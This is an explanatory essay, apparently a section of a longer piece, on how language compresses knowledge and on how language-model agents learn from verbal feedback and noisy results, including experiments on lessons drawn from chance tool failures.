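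In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) compared these languages and American English with the best vocabularies mathematically possible. In their model, a speaker has only a rough colour in mind, because the eye can't separate very similar shades. An ideal listener hears the word and works out which colours the speaker probably meant. For each language, the researchers calculated how complex its colour words were and how much information they gave the listener, then looked for the value of $\beta$ at which the language came closest to the optimum.

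The languages fell short of the optimum by 0.18 on average, where zero would be perfect. Under an older theory, which measures complexity by counting the common colour words, the shortfall was 0.70. The artificial vocabularies also divided the colours in much the same way as the real ones, although only one number, $\beta$, varied from language to language. Zaslavsky and colleagues used one set of languages to estimate how often speakers need each colour, then tested the model on others.

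The same approach has had some success outside colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends it to names for household objects and animals. The approach partly explains the order in which languages tend to acquire animal categories. It also offers an explanation for why speakers disagree about borderline cases, since a vocabulary can be efficient without sharp boundaries between categories.

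These results concern communication. In the colour model, $Y$ is the colour itself, and a word succeeds if the listener pictures the right colour. The model doesn't include decisions, such as which fruit to eat. In the table above, both two-word vocabularies give the listener one bit about the shade, so they communicate it equally well if all four shades are equally distinct, even though one vocabulary is useless for finding ripe fruit. Real shades are not equally distinct, and words that group similar shades are useful for decisions to the extent that similar-looking things also behave alike.

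Artificial learners also develop efficient colour words, even without information about what colours are useful for. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one had to communicate a colour to the other. The networks' colour words balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This depended on the networks having to use separate symbols, which suggests that any system of distinct words tends towards such efficiency. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* reports that very simple reinforcement learners also arrive at near-optimal divisions of colour.

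### Are colour words useful for acting?

Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017) provide better evidence about usefulness in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*. They asked 58 Tsimane' people, who live by farming, hunting and foraging in lowland Bolivia, 20 Spanish speakers in Bolivia and 31 English speakers in the United States to name the same 80 coloured chips. Then they calculated how uncertain a listener would be about the chip after hearing its name. English names left 3.80 bits of uncertainty on average, the same as choosing among about 14 equally likely chips. Tsimane' names left 4.88 bits, or about 29 chips. Names for warm colours such as red and yellow were more precise than names for blues and greens in all three languages and across the 110 languages of the World Color Survey.

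To find out why, Gibson and colleagues used 20,000 photographs in which other people had marked the object that stood out. Objects tended to have warm colours, and backgrounds tended to be blue or green. The more likely a colour was to appear in objects rather than backgrounds, the more precise its name was, with a correlation of about 0.5 in each of the three languages. Fruit eaten by primates with colour vision like ours also tended to have colours with precise names, which is close to what the forum comment claims about "red".

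This is still only a correlation, with other possible explanations. Gibson and colleagues point out that fruit may have evolved warm colours because primates notice them and spread the seeds. People may also name warm colours more finely because they see them more finely. *Do we feel colours?*, a review of 128 years of research, notes that people need smaller physical differences to tell warm colours apart. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* looks to the cone cells of the eye for the source of the basic two-way division of colours. If vision came first, people could have named useful distinctions because they saw them, without anyone selecting words for their usefulness.

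Foragers also don't have the most precise colour words. Gibson and colleagues showed participants two objects that differed only in colour, such as a ripe and an unripe banana, and asked them to name each one. Tsimane' speakers used colour words much less often than English speakers, and were more likely to use them for manufactured objects such as cups than for fruit. They have an extensive vocabulary for plants, which may make colour words less necessary. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) found in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many colour samples unnamed and often disagreed about what to call the rest.

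Picking fruit therefore doesn't seem to require a rich set of colour words. Red may be an exception, since it was the only colour besides black and white on which the Tsimane' agreed about as well as the other groups. The evidence suggests that people name the distinctions they need to talk about, and that these often include ones that help them act. None of these studies measured whether having a word for a distinction leads to better choices.

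### Do labels help people learn?

In 2007, Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland tested whether names help people learn categories. Participants saw pictures of two kinds of imaginary alien, which differed slightly in the shape of their heads and bases, and had to learn which kind to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, a bell or buzzer signaled whether they were right. Some participants then also saw or heard a made-up name for that kind of alien, "leebish" or "grecious". The names added no information beyond the bell or buzzer, but participants who got them learned faster than those who didn't. In the second of two experiments, which had 75 participants, watching each alien move to the place where it "lived" gave no such advantage.

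*Replication of ‘Language is not Just for Talking’* (Kaicher, 2025) repeated that second experiment online with 76 people, each of whom did 144 training trials, as in the original. Those who got names did not learn faster. People who heard the names answered correctly 8.5 percentage points more often than people who read them, but neither group clearly differed from people who got no names. *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) describes the attempt as a failure to replicate the key result.

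The failure is less decisive than it looks. The participants were 44 years old on average and did worse overall than the original participants, who were students. The analysis also treated each participant's nine scores as if they came from nine different people. This exaggerates the certainty of the gap between spoken and written names, and it makes a difference in learning speed harder to detect because lasting differences between individuals count as noise. Mertens, Colunga and Kim did find faster learning with labels in a similar task (*Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning*, 2025).

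Researchers also disagree about how much labels matter to thinking. *Language Augmented Prediction* proposes that a word draws attention to the features most typical of its category, which helps people separate signal from noise. But according to *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, the parts of the brain that process language are not active when people sort objects, although labels influence how infants and adults categorise.

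The alien experiments use the wrong kind of name to test the claim that language acts as a filter. Participants already got complete feedback, so the names could help only by making the categories easier to notice or remember. A child usually gets names instead of feedback. Knives, wrenches, toothbrushes and pens are all long and thin, but *The nature of label-induced categories* explains that a learner can tell from their names that they belong to different kinds, even before understanding what each one is for. Such names give the child information that other people gathered. The claim could therefore be true even if names make no difference to people who already get complete feedback.

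Redundant names may still help people share what they learn. In the *Mind Melds* experiment, people who learned nonsense names for categories came to see those categories in more similar ways than people who had only looked at the same pictures. Two people can pool their experience of ripe fruit only if they count roughly the same fruits as red.

### Conclusions from other people's trials

Individual words preserve only coarse distinctions, but a sentence can report what happened after thousands of decisions. A magazine needs about 19,600 trials to tell a renewal reminder that persuades 52% of subscribers from one that persuades 50%, but it can write down the result in one sentence. A model that reads that sentence doesn't have to repeat the trials.

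People also change what they pass on. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, describe a debate about how this works for colour words. On one view, learners simplify the system they inherit, and only the need to be understood keeps its words informative. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), each generation learns its words from the previous one and then uses them to communicate. Something similar probably happens to advice. Retelling shortens it, and people who act on it or argue with it may find its mistakes.

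Checking conclusions again can remove most of the false ones. Suppose people test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. Their tests confirm 80% of the right ideas and, by chance, 5% of the wrong ones. That gives 80 true conclusions and 45 false ones, so 36% of what they write down is wrong. If others test all 125 conclusions with new data and keep only those that pass, about 64 true and 2 false ones remain, so only about 3% are wrong. If people repeat the original conclusions without retesting them, the share of errors stays at 36%, however often they do so. A model trained on the resulting text gets more copies of the popular claims, but the copies are not separate evidence.

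In *Languages as designed latent spaces*, the blogger jsbarretto (2026) describes language as a space of concepts that people have built over millennia by observing and classifying the world. Almost any grammatical sentence means something, while a random image is almost always noise. On this view, a language model does well on problems that people have already described in words. The essay argues this without measurements. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) agrees that the models depend on human knowledge, and quotes Sutton himself calling them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". She warns that they learn frequent patterns best, including some undesirable ones, and that text covers rare cases poorly.

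### Where words and texts mislead

The forum comment gives the word "criminal" as an example of noise in language, because it can put murderers and jaywalkers in one category for political effect. Suppose a town lists 1,000 people as criminals, of whom 10 were violent and 990 jaywalked. Anyone who wants to know which of them are dangerous learns very little from the list. But a politician who wants voters to fear all 1,000 has chosen a different $Y$, in the terms of the bottleneck, and may find the word very effective.

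The broad word is still useful, because a court needs to know who broke the law. English also has the words "murderer" and "jaywalker", so the finer distinction survives wherever people write it down. But records and arguments that contain only the broad word can mislead systematically, like a verifier with a fixed flaw, so reading more of them doesn't reduce the error.

Reporting bias can mislead in the same way even when every published result is reported honestly. Suppose many magazines test the better reminder, but each sends each wording to only 1,000 subscribers and publishes only if the difference is statistically significant. Chance moves the measured difference by about 2.2 percentage points, so a result has to reach 4.4 points to count as significant. Only about one magazine in seven will measure a gain that large. Those that do will report an average gain of about 5.5 points, when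 the true gain is 2. A reader who averages a hundred of these articles will get a precise but badly inflated estimate, because the tests that would correct it were never published.

Gaps in the record can also favour the negative result. FORRT's *Language is not Just for Talking*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the 2007 alien study, and that attempt failed. It doesn't list the positive finding by Mertens and colleagues. According to the atlas's page on the study by Kaicher and colleagues, a missing record means only that nobody has indexed an attempt.

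Survivorship bias affects who gets to write. If 1,000 fund managers each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about one of them will beat it ten years in a row by luck alone. That manager is the most likely to publish a book about how to succeed. The book will probably credit each year's gain to a clever decision, since luck makes a poor story. Readers may believe it, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out even when they know the odds. Critics can filter out such explanations only if someone can compare the winner with managers who made similar decisions and lost.

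Other knowledge is never written down. As jsbarretto points out, programs that prove theorems may still be unable to fry an egg or fold clothes. A cook can learn from a recipe to take the egg out when the white has set, but not how the pan feels when the egg begins to stick. Some judgements in the earlier examples are similar, such as when the phone company's staff sensed from a customer's tone that she was about to leave. If nobody has named or recorded a distinction, a learner has to find it from its own results.

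### The spread that a summary leaves out

Even when a conclusion is correct, filtering out noise may remove information that a decision depends on. Suppose an adviser correctly reports that a bet gains 5% on average, because it is equally likely to add 60% to the stake or take away half of it. Someone who repeatedly stakes everything on this bet will usually be ruined. A win followed by a loss turns $100 into $160 and then $80, so after ten wins and ten losses, about $11 is left. The average over all possible outcomes of those 20 rounds is about $265, but a few extremely lucky bettors account for most of it.

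The forum commenter makes a similar complaint about people who think it is enough to always take the action with the highest expected value. The rule isn't wrong if the value being averaged reflects what the decision-maker cares about, including the harm of losing nearly everything. But a learner can calculate that value only if it knows how the outcomes are spread, and "gains 5% on average" doesn't include that information.

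The same loss occurs with single words. "Ripe" is a good guess for a reddish fruit in the earlier example, and that is enough for someone choosing a snack. But a grower who has promised a shop 100 ripe fruits has to know that about ten in every hundred reddish ones will not be ripe, and that the number will vary from crate to crate. If the grower sends exactly 100 reddish fruits, the order will almost certainly fall short. Sending 111 gives 100 ripe ones on average, so the order will still fall short nearly half the time.

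## Using language to learn from few noisy results

A written conclusion leaves out details, but it can still help a learner interpret a new result. A policy given a summary of how well similar reminders have worked is less likely to be misled by one lucky week. Language can also serve as feedback, because a sentence about what went wrong contains more information than a score. Both uses could reduce the number of results a learner needs, but both can lead it to a wrong conclusion when a result was due to chance.

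### Weighing a new result against earlier knowledge

Suppose a policy predicts, from text about many renewal campaigns, that a new reminder will persuade 50% of subscribers, give or take 2 percentage points. It sends the reminder to ten people, and seven renew. The estimated renewal rate from these results alone would be 70%, but ten results are weak evidence against such a confident prediction.

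Bayes' rule gives the right balance between the two. The expectation, called the prior, can take the form of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. Beta(312, 312) has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 2 points. It works as if the policy had already seen 312 renewals and 312 refusals, so new results simply add to those counts. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimate is

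$$\hat p=\frac{312+s}{624+n}=\frac{624}{624+n}\times 0.5+\frac{n}{624+n}\times\frac{s}{n}$$

With seven successes in ten, the estimated success rate is 319/634, or 50.3%. The new results get 1.6% of the weight. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior "shrinkage".

Shrinkage removes nearly all the noise if the prior is right. When the true rate is 50%, an estimate from ten results alone has a standard error of about 16 points, and combining those results with the prior reduces it to about 0.25 points. An inexact prior can also help. After ten trials, the combined estimate has a lower squared error on average than the results alone as long as the true rate is between about 35% and 65%.

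But if the true rate is 70%, the policy needs about 624 trials for its estimate to reach 60%, and nearly 12,000 for it to reach 69%, because the prior discounts a real difference as heavily as one caused by luck. After 1,000 trials, the prior makes the estimate worse unless the true rate is within about 3 points of 50%.

With a less confident prior, the estimate changes faster. If the prior is 50% give or take 10 points, or Beta(12, 12), seven successes in ten move the estimate to 55.9%, and about 24 trials are enough to reach 60% when the true rate is 70%. The policy therefore needs a measure of how reliable its prior is, but text often gives a typical result without its uncertainty. If magazines publish only their most impressive tests, a prior based on them may be both confident and wrong.

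Only experiments can show how a language model weighs results, because it doesn't store a Beta distribution for every question. Researchers often test this with bandit tasks, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites research finding that language models in repeated-choice tasks weigh good and bad outcomes unequally and react strongly to the most recent ones. The formula above gives every outcome equal weight, because each success or failure adds one to a count regardless of when it happens.

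### Feedback that explains the mistake

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, while a critique can identify the step that went wrong. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used critiques to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answers a question, reads a critique written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and tries again. The aim is to improve the model's first attempts, because users won't supply a critique before the first answer.

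Rewarding both attempts often fails to do this, because the policy can get better at following critiques without getting better at answering unaided. Song and colleagues therefore developed two other methods. In self-distillation, the model answers the prompt $x_0$ with $y_0$, reads the critique and writes a revised answer $y_1$. The update then treats $y_1$ as if it were an answer to the original prompt alone:

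$$A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0),\qquad A(y_1)=R(y_1)-\operatorname{mean}\bigl(R(y_0)\bigr)$$

The baseline is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose 10% of first attempts and 95% of revisions are right. All eight revisions in a group would then be right 66% of the time. If the baseline were the average reward of the revisions, as in GRPO, those groups would produce no update. With the first attempts as the baseline, each right revision gets an advantage of about +0.9.

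The update is biased because the model wrote $y_1$ after reading a critique that the formula leaves out. The usual correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the answer's probability without the critique to its probability with it. Over a long answer, this ratio can vary enormously and make training unstable. Song and colleagues got better results without the correction, accepting some bias in exchange for less noise.

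Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique of its answer word by word, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. The model can therefore learn from a failed answer even if every attempt at the problem scored zero. The trained model can also critique its own answers when it is used, but the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

The table gives the accuracy of first attempts after training, without any critique. The models in the two mathematics rows trained on problems from the DAPO set.

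| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

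The gains were large on the first three tasks, which are reasoning puzzles, and much smaller in mathematics. On LitBench, a creative-writing test that a language model scored out of ten, GRPO reached 6.83, self-distillation 8.80 and feedback modelling 8.40. On every task, self-distillation and feedback modelling also beat Feedback Descent, which uses critiques to improve text without changing the model's parameters.

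Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing them with a sentence that gave only the verdict, correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse. Some of the gain may be knowledge passed on from the larger model, which has about 30 times as many parameters. The puzzles and mathematics problems also have fixed answers, so a wrong answer always contains a mistake to critique.

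### Feedback as part of the prompt

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, removed the reward from the update. Their model sees a question together with the feedback that an answer received, and learns to reproduce that answer, good or bad. In use, a favourable comment in the prompt asks for an answer that would earn such a comment. In a second stage, the model answers under favourable comments, receives new feedback on those answers, and trains on the feedback it actually got. In theory, the trained policy is

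$$\pi(o\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,o)$$

where $c$ is the feedback. This is Bayes' rule again. The original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ supplies the prior, and $p(c\mid x,o)$ is the chance that answer $o$ would receive that feedback. Luo and colleagues show that, for favourable feedback, the same policy also solves a reinforcement-learning problem with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty can therefore act as a prior, which is why it both steadies training and slows it down.

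The formula also shows that noise weakens the effect of this kind of training without reversing it, because the model learns from good and bad outcomes in the proportions in which they occur. Suppose the feedback is only whether a subscriber renewed, and the original model is equally likely to choose a wording that persuades 52% of subscribers or one that persuades 50%. Asking for a renewal raises the probability of the better wording to 0.52/(0.52 + 0.50), or 51%. Each round of the second stage multiplies the odds by 1.04, so reaching 90% takes about 56 rounds, even if each round has enough results to measure both rates exactly.

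Luo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model using feedback from GPT-5-nano. The model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical grades from the same judge, reached about the same score, 38.4%. Training only on correct answers reached 30.4%, which was better than the first stage. Luo and colleagues explain that learning from all feedback without filtering inevitably absorbs noise.

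The model learned to use the comments. It solved 68.5% of MATH-500 problems when the prompt contained a favourable comment, but 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent. In a separate comparison, casual, user-style remarks gave a final score 2.5 points lower than professional reviews. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

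### Learning without changing the model

Written feedback can also improve a system whose parameters stay fixed. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, a model that fails a task writes a critique of its own attempt and reads it before trying again. According to *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026), Reflexion solved 91% of the programming problems in the HumanEval set, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection.

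*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from single attempts to the instructions a system uses for every task. GEPA runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any text the grader produced, such as compiler errors. From these, a language model identifies which instructions caused the failures and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. Later changes start from prompts in the pool that do best on at least one validation task, so the search doesn't depend on a single prompt.

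With Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.9% on six tasks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 45.2% for the original prompts. GEPA used about 3,900 rollouts per task on average, while GRPO used 24,000. GEPA used most of its rollouts only to check new prompts. GRPO scored higher on AIME 2025, 38% to 32%, so rewriting instructions may help less when a task depends on mathematical skill.

GEPA's check on each new prompt would be much weaker in a noisy environment. If every prompt had a 50% chance of success on each task, a new prompt would still beat the old one 41% of the time in a batch of ten tasks. A larger validation set helps, but if GEPA picked the best of 20 such prompts using 300 tasks, the winner's measured success rate would still be about 5 percentage points too high.

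### When the failure was bad luck

When a program fails its tests, there is always an error to find. But a good reminder may fail because the subscriber has just lost her job, in which case there may be nothing to correct. A model that has to explain the failure anyway may invent a cause and store it as a rule for later tasks.

A model's explanation for a failure can be made up even when chance has little effect on the result. Dixit and colleagues examined Reflexion's records from ALFWorld, a simulated household where the only feedback GPT-3.5 received was whether it had succeeded. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed any reflection, at least half of the later reflections nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the right object. When the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

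When Dixit and colleagues erased the model's memory before each attempt, it solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try. Those two had taken it seven and eight tries when it kept its reflections. It still failed the other 14, so false memories were not the only obstacle. When the model received a list of its failed actions, extracted by a program, the share of its reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, and it solved three tasks.

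To isolate the effect of luck, Nakayashiki built 256 simulated work tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. A log gave the results of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki also scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and chose whether that tool succeeded or failed with a temporary error. A language model then wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A new session of the same model read the log, the previous result and the lesson, then chose a tool for the next run.

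After the better tool failed by chance, 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average when they had read the lesson. When they read an irrelevant fact instead, they chose it 0.4% of the time, although they saw the same log and knew about the same failure. The models could therefore weigh one failure against a long record, but reading the lesson made them worse at it.

The models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading such a lesson and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one case, Opus wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the same tool. In another, Qwen reasonably advised switching tools immediately after an error within the same run, but in the next session it applied this advice to a new run. Since each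 model read only its own lessons, the experiment can't show whether a model's errors came mainly from writing the lessons or from reading them.

In the task where Opus wrote its lesson, the better tool had succeeded in 210 of 240 runs, or 87.5%, and the other in 145 of 240, or 60.4%. One more failure lowers the better tool's rate to 87.1%, which is no reason to switch. But this calculation assumes that the tool hasn't changed. If there is a 1% chance that it has broken and will now fail every time, one failure raises that chance to about 7%, and the tool is still the better choice. A second failure in a row raises it to about 39%, and switching becomes sensible.

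Nakayashiki's results partly fit this reasoning. The lessons raised the rate of worse choices by 4.2 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and by 18.1 points in the half without it. Some of those worse choices may reflect a reasonable suspicion that the tool had broken, but in the example, a single failure would justify switching only if the chance of a breakdown was above about 5%.

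Lessons from lucky successes did almost no harm. After a lucky success with the worse tool, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% without it. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank instructs the model to explain why a failed run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something needs to change.

A search before the study found no earlier experiment with this design, and nobody has replicated the study. Language models did most of the work, including the reviews, and no outside researcher has assessed it. Each session included only one lesson, so the study doesn't show what happens when hundreds of lessons accumulate.

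Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied accumulation but did not separate luck from other causes. They ran ReasoningBank and another memory system three times each on web-browsing tasks, using GPT-5-mini. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs with memory than between runs without it. On the WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks were ordered roughly from easy to hard, though that gain could be chance. ReasoningBank lowered the rate by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled.

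The agent learned one false lesson from lucky results. When a map website failed to load in time, the agent sometimes estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path over the earth's surface. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method. The earlier in a run it saved the method, the more often it used the formula in later tasks.

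### Writing lessons that allow for luck

A written rule can do more damage than a single bad update. In policy-gradient training, one unlucky result shifts the parameters slightly, and later results can shift them back. A rule such as "never use this tool" changes every later choice at once. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such a rule also prevents its own correction, because an agent that avoids a tool never collects evidence that the tool works. An agent that drops any tool after its first failure has an 88% chance of dropping a 90% reliable tool within 20 uses.

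Waiting for more results makes such mistakes much rarer. If the agent reviews 20 uses and writes a warning only if at least six failed, it has about a 1% chance of wrongly warning against the tool that works 90% of the time, and an 87% chance of warning against one that works only 60% of the time.

The lesson should also record how many results it is based on, including the successes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes a safeguard that requires three actual failures to be cited in any reflection that a tool is unreliable. This would block rules with no evidence, but a tool that works 90% of the time has an 89% chance of failing at least three times in 50 uses. "Failed 5 times in 50" is more useful than "failed 5 times" because a later session can add its own results and update the estimate, as with the Beta prior.

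*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a memory that stores each lesson with its evidence and the conditions where it does and doesn't apply. This could help with advice like Qwen's, which was sound only within a single run. But after a successful run, the prompt requires the model to cite events showing that a decision was necessary for the success. One run can't show that if the outcome was partly luck, so the model may make up a convincing story instead.

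Changing the instructions for writing lessons also helps. Nakayashiki added a note asking the model to judge a decision only by what was known beforehand, and the rate of worse choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instructions after successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 18%. Nakayashiki didn't test either change on a tool that had actually broken, where a model that dismisses failures as chance would be slow to switch.

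A lesson can also be tested before it is added to memory. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes trying each lesson on similar tasks and on tasks where it might not apply. Some lessons helped on the similar tasks but did harm on the others, and adding a condition for when to use them fixed some of these lessons.

When results are noisy, an agent has to repeat each of these tests. By the earlier sample-size formula, it needs about 37 runs of each tool to distinguish one that works 87.5% of the time from one that works 60.4%. That is practical for a tool it uses every day. But comparing the two renewal reminders still takes thousands of trials, however good the model's explanation of why one should work better.

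## Whether skill from clean environments carries over to noisy ones

When real results are this expensive, developers have good reason to first teach a model as much as they can in environments where results are quick and certain. A policy trained on mathematics and code and then deployed at the phone company would face tools that sometimes fail and customers who contradict themselves. It would have to estimate how likely each customer is to leave, and improve its offers using results that depend partly on luck.

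A policy may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may recover well from a failed tool but still be certain of all its wrong answers, or it may give accurate probabilities but drop a good offer after one unlucky day. Clean training that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

### Unreliable tools and unexpected moves

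Roboticists met this problem early, because a simulated robot can practise far more than a real one but the simulator never gets the friction quite right. Their standard solution is domain randomisation (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *AgentRobustBench*), in which the simulator changes the friction, masses, textures and sensor noise from one attempt to the next. The policy then can't rely on any single value, and the real robot's conditions are more likely to fall within the range the policy has practised on. Some versions widen the range as the policy improves, as researchers did in 2019 to train a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube.

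Domain randomisation adds variation to training on purpose. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found cases where a learner did better without it. They built small versions of the Atari games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and calculated the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. Then they added a random number $\delta_{s'}$ to each possible result and rescaled the probabilities so that they still added up to 1:

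$$T_\delta(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{|S|\,T(s'\mid s,a)+\delta_{s'}}{|S|+\sum_{s'}\delta_{s'}}$$

$|S|$ is the number of possible situations. In the altered game, a move occasionally leads to a position that the normal rules don't allow.

Bono and colleagues trained one group of agents in the original game and another in a version with added noise, then tested both groups in the noisy version. They averaged results over 500 agents of each kind, most of which trained for 1,000 games. In several of the 60 variations of the three games, the agents trained in the original game scored higher than those trained with the noise. This also happened in some versions of Pac-Man where the ghosts could teleport.

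With unlimited experience and perfect learning, agents trained in the altered game would play it at least as well as any others, so the advantage must come from how the agents learn. One possible cause is their fixed learning rate, which moves each estimate 5% of the way towards the newest result. However long training lasts, such an estimate is only about as reliable as an average of 39 results, which may be enough in the original game but too few in the noisier one.

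Bono and colleagues looked for an explanation by counting the combinations of situation and action that only one of the two groups of agents had explored. When the groups had explored nearly the same combinations, the clean-trained agents did as well as the noise-trained ones or better. When their experience differed a lot, the noise-trained agents tended to do better. Similarly, a tennis player who trains indoors can learn good strokes without wind, but will struggle against a smash if they never faced one in training.

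The link with exploration was moderate, with correlations of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong. The paper reports both as positive, although under its own definitions they would have to be negative to fit this explanation. Most of the agents were also tables with one number for each combination, though a small neural network gave consistent results in Pac-Man. Even the original Pac-Man was only relatively clean, because its ghosts moved at random.

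### Language models with faulty tools

A language model can't explore every situation it will meet, so the result from small games may not apply to it. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to serve simulated customers using software tools. They compared ordinary training with noisy training, in which some customers were vague, changed their minds or gave irrelevant details, and some tools returned errors, incomplete answers or wrong information.

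At most half of the 64 attempts at each task had noise, and the amount of noise increased only when the model did nearly as well with it as without it. The training program compared each attempt only with others of the same kind, noisy or clean. Otherwise an attempt would have earned credit just because its tools worked.

The table gives success rates averaged over six areas, including retail, airlines and food delivery. "Ordinary training" is GSPO, a close relative of GRPO.

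| Training | 8B model, clean tests | 8B model, noisy tests | 32B model, clean tests | 32B model, noisy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 19.3% | 14.9% | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Clean only | 28.6% | 22.1% | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Clean and noisy | 29.9% | 25.9% | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Training without noise raised the smaller model's score by 9.3 points on clean tests and 7.2 points on noisy ones. For the larger model, the gains were 7.3 and 6.0 points. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore carried over to noisy conditions. Adding noise to the training raised scores on the noisy tests by another 4 to 5 points.

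Noise-trained models also did slightly better on the clean tests in all six areas and at both sizes. But those twelve comparisons involve only two noise-trained models, so one lucky training run could account for half of them.

Too much noise made training less effective. In a separate test on food delivery, the 8B model scored 11.75% on noisy tasks before training, 16.00% after clean training and 21.50% after training on the mixture. When Chen and colleagues put noise into every attempt, it reached only 13.25%. It also scored 14.75% on clean tasks, compared with 21.25% for the clean-trained model. This agrees with the finding from the Atari games that a learner may need some clean practice to master the basics.

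Zhou and colleagues found less encouraging results for clean training. They took 199 tasks that require a single correct call to a software tool and altered them in 22 ways based on documented faults. Spelling mistakes and rephrased requests lowered the accuracy of the 21 tested models by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading names and descriptions, which made the wrong tool look cheaper or faster, lowered it by about 40 points on average.

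In another set of tests, the first tool call always failed, for example with a timeout, and the model had one more turn to make the correct call. Scores fell by about 30 points on average. The next table shows four versions of the same three-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Accuracy without faults | Accuracy after the first call fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
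| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks made a small model better at those tasks but worse at recovering from a failure. Two other small models showed the same pattern, although recovery fell by only about a point in one of them. Imitation training did far more harm, leaving a model that almost never recovered.

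The altered tasks in the last row contained misspellings, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no failed calls. The model trained on them still recovered from failed calls more often than the clean-trained model. It stopped without making a second call in about 240 of 1,194 tests, compared with about 380 for the clean-trained model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on awkward inputs made the model more persistent, and calculate that this closed 27% of the gap caused by failed calls. But the original model lost 23.7 points when a call failed, and the model trained on altered tasks lost almost as many, 23.1. Much of the apparent benefit of altered training therefore came from avoiding the damage that clean training does.

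Clean training probably helped in one study and hurt in the other because the tasks were different. Chen's models held long conversations in which they could make a mistake, notice it and try something else, so they practised recovery even when every tool worked. Zhou's models trained on stored examples without running any tools, so they never had to try again after an error.

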